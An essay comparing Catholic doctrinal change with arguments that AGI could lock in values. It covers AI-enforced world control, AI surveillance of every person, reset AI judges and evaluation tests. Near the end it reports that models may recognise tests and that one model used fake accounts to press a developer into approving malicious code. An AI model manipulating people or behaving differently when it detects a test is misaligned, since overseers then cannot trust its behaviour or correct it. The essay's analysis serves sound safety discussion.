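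The record on slavery is less consistent. *Romanus Pontifex*, a bull (a formal papal document) from Nicholas V, confirmed the Portuguese king's right to conquer non-Christians and reduce them to perpetual slavery. In 1537 Paul III declared that nobody should enslave the peoples of the Americas, and in 1839 Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade. Yet in 1866, in reply to a missionary bishop in Ethiopia, the Holy Office said that Christians could lawfully buy and sell slaves under certain conditions. The Second Vatican Council condemned slavery a century later, and in 1993 John Paul II quoted that condemnation when explaining that some acts are wrong in all circumstances.

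In the *Joint Statement of the Dicasteries for Culture and Education and for Promoting* (2023), two Vatican departments repudiated the "doctrine of discovery", the legal theory that European settlers gained rights over land by finding it. Some scholars trace the theory to *Romanus Pontifex* and similar bulls. The departments replied that these bulls dealt with politics and "have never been considered expressions of the Catholic faith". Vatican News' *Vatican formally repudiates Doctrine of Discovery* (2023) went further and reported that they were never part of the magisterium. But the departments also cited Paul III's bull of 1537 as evidence that popes had upheld indigenous rights. Treating the bulls differently can be defended, since Nicholas was granting privileges to a king and Paul was declaring a general principle, but the distinction favours the Church and was drawn more than five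 hundred years after Nicholas's bull.

Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), concerns artificial intelligence and human dignity. One paragraph, reprinted in *The apology and thank you in 'Magnifica Humanitas' (full quotes)* (Hattrup, 2026), discusses slavery and the development of doctrine together. Leo admits that the Holy See intervened several times to regulate and legitimise subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels". He dates the first absolute condemnation of slavery to the nineteenth century, notably under Leo XIII, and asks for pardon. John Paul II had asked forgiveness for what Christians did in the slave trade, but *Pope Leo XIV makes historic apology for the Catholic Church's role* (Winfield and Santalucia, 2026) describes Leo as apologising for the Holy See's own part.

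Leo calls the change on slavery "a clear example of the Church's growth in understanding" of revealed truth. In his account, the Church always affirmed the dignity of every human being but took eighteen centuries to recognise fully that slavery was incompatible with it. If so, the principle the Church held throughout was too general to settle whether a Christian could own another person.

In *Quanta cura* (1864), Pius IX condemned the opinion that freedom of conscience and worship is a personal right that every well-ordered society should proclaim in law. In 1965, only 101 years later, the bishops at the Second Vatican Council voted by 2,308 to 70 that people have such a right and that constitutions should recognise it. They added that this left untouched the traditional teaching on the duty of people and societies towards the true religion. Benedict XVI acknowledged the change more openly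 in a speech in December 2005, saying that the council had kept the Church's deeper identity but had "reviewed or even corrected certain historical decisions".

Popes used capital punishment in the Papal States until 1870, and Vatican City kept it in law until 1969. The catechism of the 1990s still allowed it where nothing else could protect society, though John Paul II thought such cases almost never arose. Francis removed the exception in 2018, pointing to better prisons and a deeper awareness of human dignity. Better prisons are a change in circumstances, so a defender of continuity can easily accept that reason. The appeal to dignity is harder to reconcile with continuity, because a prisoner in 1566 had as much dignity as one today. In 2024 the doctrinal office wrote that the death penalty violates human dignity "regardless of the circumstances", which makes the change hard to explain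 by circumstances alone.

### Two that held

The creed that Catholics recite at Sunday Mass comes from the councils of Nicaea in 325 and Constantinople in 381. Its central claim, that Jesus is fully God, has remained the official belief of Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches through all their divisions.

Even so, Latin Christians made one famous addition to the creed. The text of 381 says the Holy Spirit proceeds from the Father, and they added *filioque*, "and the Son". The phrase spread from Spain to the Frankish kingdoms. Around 810 Pope Leo III accepted the doctrine but refused to alter the creed, and had the original wording engraved on silver plates in Rome. Rome adopted the addition in 1014, probably under pressure from the German king Henry II. Eastern Christians object to the doctrine and to one part of the Church changing a shared text on its own authority. The version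 that Bertone and Ratzinger attach to the modern profession includes the phrase, although recent popes have omitted it when praying with eastern patriarchs.

The condemnation of abortion is better evidence that values can last, because people in every century have wanted to do what it forbids. The *Didache*, a Christian manual from around the year 100, already prohibits abortion, and no pope or council has taught that it is permissible. The reasoning and the penalties have varied. Thomas Aquinas followed Aristotle in thinking that a fetus receives a human soul only some weeks after conception, and medieval church law generally treated abortion before that point as a grave sin but not as homicide. In 1588 Sixtus V applied the penalties for homicide at every stage. Gregory XIV restored the distinction three years later, and Pius IX dropped it in 1869 when he revised the rules on excommunication.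 In 1974 the Church's doctrinal office declined to say when the soul arrives, and argued that doubt was reason enough not to kill. In 2016 Francis let all priests absolve people of abortion, a power that had formally belonged to bishops and the priests they authorised.

Six well-known cases cannot show how often Catholic teaching changes. A fair estimate would start with everything the Church taught in, say, 1500 and follow it forward, as Rost and colleagues did with the abbeys they studied.

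### Development or reversal

John Henry Newman, an Anglican priest about to become a Catholic, gave the classic defence in *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845). He accepted that the Church of his day taught things that early Christians had not stated, and argued that an idea has to grow if it is alive. To tell growth from corruption, he proposed seven tests:

- The idea keeps its basic type, as an animal does while it grows.
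- Its underlying principles continue.
- It can absorb outside material without losing its identity.
- Later doctrines follow logically from earlier ones.
- Early hints anticipate what comes later.
- Additions conserve and strengthen what came before.
- It stays vigorous over a long time.

The sixth test looks most useful here, since a doctrine that reverses an earlier one does not conserve it. But the result depends on what counts as the earlier doctrine. The council of 1965 overturned it if it was "slavery can be lawful", but strengthened it if it was "every person has dignity". Newman did not expect his tests to settle such disputes. He called them "instruments rather than warrants of right decisions", and thought that Christians needed an infallible authority to judge which developments were true. The Church must therefore judge its own case, and it cannot consult the bishops of 1455.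 Finnveden and colleagues hope that a preserved mind would allow that kind of consultation.

John T. Noonan Jr., a Catholic historian and American federal judge, argued in *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005) that the Church had come to forbid some practices it once permitted and to allow others it once condemned. His examples were slavery, usury, religious liberty and the Church's growing readiness to dissolve some marriages. He thought a living moral tradition should learn in this way. The Society of St Pius X agrees with him that the Second Vatican Council reversed the teaching on religious liberty, but concludes that the council was wrong.

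Cardinal Avery Dulles replied to Noonan in the magazine *First Things* the same year. He argued that the popes had condemned the forms of slavery that strip people of all rights, and that milder kinds of servitude will always exist. On interest he pointed to changes in the economy, and on religious liberty to changes in the state. Leo XIV has since made the argument about slavery harder to use, because he describes the nineteenth-century condemnation as absolute and the earlier tolerance as a wound. Defenders can still make the narrower claim that none of these teachings was ever dogma.

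For solemn definitions, anyone can check this claim in advance. The Vatican's current code of church law provides that no doctrine counts as infallibly defined "unless this is manifestly evident", and the 1917 Code had a similar rule. A reader in 1950 could therefore have seen that the 1566 Catechism defined nothing about executions. The status of *Quanta cura* was less clear, and some Catholic theologians thought it infallible. Since 1870 no pope or council has openly revoked a solemn definition. This record supports the defenders, but it was easier to achieve than it sounds, because many of these definitions concern matters such as Mary's conception, where new evidence or social change is unlikely to force the Church to revise them.

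The claim is much harder to check for the ordinary and universal magisterium, which leaves no document to inspect. The philosopher Edward Feser and the political scientist Joseph Bessette tried to do so for capital punishment in *By Man Shall His Blood Be Shed* (2017). They cited support from scripture, early Christian writers and many popes, and concluded that the Church had irreversibly taught that capital punishment could be legitimate. Francis revised the Catechism's teaching on it the next year. Either he contradicted irrevocable teaching, as Feser argues, or two careful Catholic scholars had misjudged what was irrevocable. Someone applying the same standard in 1866 could have made a similar case for the lawfulness of slavery. In this part of Catholic teaching, people have mostly said "it was never dogma" after the teaching has changed. The current system for ranking doctrines is also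 recent, although theologians had long graded them in other ways.

In 1998, Bertone and Ratzinger listed particular teachings as irrevocable, including those on euthanasia and women priests, which makes a better test possible in the future. If a later pope ordains women, defenders will not be able to say that nobody had classified the teaching as irrevocable beforehand. The list did not mention contraception or just war. National Catholic Reporter (2026) reports that Leo calls the Church's just war theory "outdated" in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

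### What Catholics believe

The Church has kept its ban on contraception, although most Catholics in the countries surveyed want the teaching to change. In 1966 most members of a papal commission advised Paul VI to relax the ban. A minority objected that the Church would then have to admit it had wrongly condemned many people, and that Catholics would doubt its authority on other matters. Paul sided with the minority in *Humanae vitae* (1968). Past rulings can therefore keep a teaching in place even when many of the Church's own advisers no longer find the case for it convincing. Theologians still dispute whether the ban is infallible.

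Evans and Starr (2024), in *Many Catholics in the U.S. and Latin America Want the Church to*, surveyed 5,676 Catholics in the United States and six Latin American countries for the Pew Research Center. Majorities in all seven countries wanted the Church to allow birth control, from 63 per cent in Brazil to 86 per cent in Argentina. Opinion had changed little in most of these countries over a decade, though support rose by 12 points in Peru and fell by 12 in Brazil. The survey did not cover Africa or Asia. Its questions were about what the Church should allow, not what respondents do or consider sinful, and did not mention that the Church already accepts natural methods of spacing births.

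Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) reports, from a sample of 1,787, that 84 per cent of U.S. Catholics wanted the Church to allow birth control. Among those who attend Mass every week, 72 per cent did.

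## Which of the Church's limits AI would remove

Finnveden and colleagues give four reasons why past governments were unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They also describe a fifth limit, that a text does not contain answers to questions its writers never considered. They had sovereign states in mind for the first four, but the Church has faced all five. They argue that AGI could remove each one.

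### Outsiders and rebels

Foreign armies have imprisoned popes and taken their territory, and the papacy recovered partly because other foreign powers protected it. Finnveden and colleagues' remedy is a world government, or another institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no outsider could threaten. It would also escape outside pressure short of invasion. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Bryan Caplan, an economist whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. To survive natural disasters, the institution would keep supplies and copies of its AI systems and records all over the world.

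The Church's rebels have often left it, but the most damaging revolt against a pope, in 1378, came from the cardinals who had just elected him. Finnveden and colleagues treat this kind of rebellion, in which a regime's own supporters turn on it or stand aside, as the easier kind to prevent. Loyal AI systems would command the army, gather intelligence and produce energy and goods, so people could not bring the regime down by refusing to cooperate.

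To stop rebels who have no inside help, the regime could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, eight advanced AI chips rented for about $10 an hour and provided roughly as much computing power as a human brain, or more. Finnveden and colleagues expect that price to fall and think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that a regime might need no surveillance if it could design its citizens to support it.

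### Death and new technology

The papacy has changed hands more than 260 times, and each new pope has brought his own views. AI systems do not age, and copies stored in several places would protect them from accidents and assassins. AGI might also lead to medicine that stops human ageing. MacAskill imagines Stalin making copies of himself in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them. The equivalent in the Church would be a pope replacing every cardinal who elects his successor with a copy of himself.

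The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Ending ageing would make a bigger difference to popes, who nearly always die in office. Even so, a ruler who never died could change his mind. Pius IX, who reigned for almost 32 years, began as a reformer and turned against liberalism after a revolution drove him from Rome in 1848.

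Technological and social change has also affected the Church, most clearly when printing helped Protestantism spread and when commercial lending became a normal part of economic life. Finnveden and colleagues expect this source of instability to disappear once people have invented every major technology. A dominant institution might become stable sooner, because no invention would let a weak rival overtake it. It could also forbid new technology so that its old rules continued to fit the world they were written for. Such a ban might mean staying on Earth, where the sun will make complex life impossible in one or two billion years.

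### Questions a text cannot answer

Popes and bishops found no direct ruling on modern banking or embryo research in Scripture, so they had to work out answers themselves. AI would help first with keeping the text intact. On the forum where Finnveden and colleagues presented their paper, a commenter, Trammell, asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden assumed that each bit had about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, and that the computer reset every bit once a day to the majority value among its copies. With one copy, a given bit would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of never flipping. With three, the petabyte would still contain a million or more errors. With five, the chance of having no errors would be about 99.99 per cent. Keeping five such sets in different places, to guard against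 accidents, would take 25 petabytes in total. Trammell wondered whether so much duplication would weaken a society against its rivals, and Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need it.

Preventing copying errors would solve a minor problem for the Church. None of the changes in its teaching on usury, slavery, religious liberty or capital punishment began with such an error, and Latin Christians added *filioque* to the creed on purpose.

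Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose using the stored mind as a judge. If it were an AI, it could first talk at length with the founders about how their principles applied to borderline cases. When a hard case arose, the institution would start the judge from its original state, explain the case and ask for a ruling. The judge would remember no earlier cases, so deciding them could not have changed it. The order in which it heard the facts of the new case might still affect its ruling, so the institution could start many copies, brief each one differently and let them discuss the result. If their disagreements looked random, it could take a majority vote.

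AI systems doing everyday work would need longer memories, and the institution would often reset them to a thoroughly tested state. For jobs that require long experience, such as research, copies that had spent less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea.

### A central interpreter and the magisterium

Finnveden and colleagues tentatively suggest that, if the founders' values were complex, such an institution would do better to have one central interpreter of them and build its other AI systems to follow that interpretation. The institution could then put a lot of effort into getting the interpretation right. Supervisors would only have to check that a system could roughly predict the interpreter's rulings and aimed to follow them, and the system would consult the interpreter in unfamiliar cases. If each system interpreted the values for itself, the systems might slowly diverge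 and end up in conflict. A single faulty interpreter could mislead all the other systems, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters and settling their disagreements before the other systems act on a ruling.

This interpreter is similar in design to the magisterium, though the paper does not make the comparison. The pope and bishops rule on what revelation means, and other Catholics owe a degree of assent even to rulings that are not final. Someone who is unsure can ask Rome, as the missionary bishop in Ethiopia did about slavery in 1866. A general council lets several interpreters settle a dispute before they announce the answer. Protestants, who have no central interpreter, have divided into many churches that read the same Bible differently.

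The comparison fails because the Church cannot bring back the apostles and must rely on new interpreters, who grew up in a particular society and keep learning from it in office. Francis and Leo XIV both attributed changes in doctrine to a growing understanding of human dignity. An AI judge stored in 1455 would know only what its operators told it about the following centuries, and might well rule on slavery as Nicholas V did. Catholics would object that the Holy Spirit guides the magisterium, so it has never been cut off from its source.

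Church officials also cannot tell whether a priest who recites the profession of faith believes it. Finnveden and colleagues hope that supervisors could learn whether an AI is sincere by examining its internal computations. A pope who installed a stored AI judge could not stop the next pope from switching it off, because every pope has the same authority over church law. The judge could keep doctrine fixed only if popes lost the power to overrule it.

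### Whether an AI's values would stay fixed

Error correction protects stored data and makes programs run correctly, but it does not prevent a correctly running program from changing itself. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and this could leave its goals unchanged if they were stored in a separate file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that new experiences might shift an AI's goals if they were stored the same way. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change, as the meaning of "usury" did when lending became part of ordinary commerce.

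An institution that feared this enough could keep its AI systems away from troubling arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy. With these options and the resets, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

Wei Dai, another commenter on the forum post by Finnveden and colleagues, doubted that anyone could reliably block every misleading argument. He imagined a civilisation locked into maximising pleasure, where an AI system finds an argument for a design that would supposedly produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that AI systems throughout the civilisation share, so they adopt the design and believe they are still pursuing the original aim. Majority voting among copies of the system would not catch the mistake,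 because they would all make it.

Finnveden broadly agreed, but replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under different conditions and ask many different people and AI systems to review it. An extremely cautious civilisation could give most of its AI systems narrow jobs and let none of them do anything resembling ethics, though he thought this a bad idea. Wei Dai answered that new technology often raises philosophical questions, so it would be hard to have one without the other. He also asked how much value lock-in would sacrifice. If the only workable method wasted 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, he thought this would be more important to know than whether the method was feasible.

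### Competition

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that immortality alone would not give an AI fixed values or control of the world. He notes that software can last indefinitely, but that it decays and its values often change. Many immortal beings could also compete without any of them winning. He thinks the takeover MacAskill describes would need something like a single AI that rapidly outgrew everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asked whether natural selection would resume if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another. Other critics argue that no civilisation has had much central control over its culture, so values might keep changing even if every AI did what its owners wanted.

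These objections bear mainly on how likely lock-in is. The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that most of the world's leading powers have agreed to create a dominant institution. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that a country could also lock in values within its own borders, and that two countries could bind themselves with a treaty enforced by AI. But he accepts that a single country's values would last indefinitely only if that country later came to dominate the world or could reliably keep its share of power.

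The Church has never had uncontested dominance. Even the most powerful medieval popes depended on kings to fight for them, and most of Asia was beyond their reach. Its record therefore cannot show how a Church without rivals would have treated its doctrine. It recognised a right to religious freedom in 1965, ninety-five years after it lost the Papal States. This sequence fits Hanson's emphasis on competition, though much else changed in between.

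### Communities that want to stay the same

A religious community might use AI to resist change without trying to rule anyone else. Parents who want to keep their children away from mainstream culture now have to vet books, find suitable teachers and live near families who agree with them. The children may later lack the qualifications and contacts they need to earn a living. Some people concerned about AI safety expect AI to make such isolation much easier. AI could write thousands of engaging novels that share the parents' beliefs, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If people no longer had to work, the lack of qualifications and contacts would also matter less.

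AI could strengthen the motive too. It might fill the outside world with highly addictive media and manipulation tailored to each person, which would give parents good reason to be afraid. A pastor could ask an AI how to keep his congregation faithful and receive a detailed plan. If medicine ended ageing, the elders who adopted the plan might still run the community in the year 3000.

People who think carefully may want their beliefs to follow the evidence if they already value truth-seeking above most other things. But a devout person whose AI called his faith unfounded might well switch to an AI that disagreed. The scenario is a forecast, and it assumes that AI remains obedient, power remains widely spread and governments allow this degree of isolation.

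The Catholic Church would be hard to seal off in this way, because its members live among everyone else. A small group with its own priests and schools, such as the Society of St Pius X, could seal itself off more easily. It would then preserve its values only among its own members, which is far short of global value lock-in.

### Checking an AI's values

All these remedies require people to give an AI the values they intend and to confirm that it has them. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this, but argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the problem, because the AI would not have to be smarter than humans and a dominant institution would have no rivals forcing it to rush. They propose testing each system in simulated crises. Testers at least as capable as the system should be able to spot any clue that would show it that the crisis is a test.

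Developers cannot yet rely on such tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims or behaviour their developers did not intend) that it has failed to detect. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

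The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October and, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), questioned its methodology. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they write that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They expect different terms for future reviews. Outsiders who have only a developer's own account of its models cannot independently confirm what values those models hold.

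A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows how hard it can be to interpret good behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to expose bad behaviour, and explains where each method falls short.

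These findings concern models that competing companies build quickly, so they do not refute the claim that a patient institution could eventually succeed. But anyone who tried to lock in values with today's methods could easily store an AI that only appeared to share them, and each reset would then restore the wrong values.
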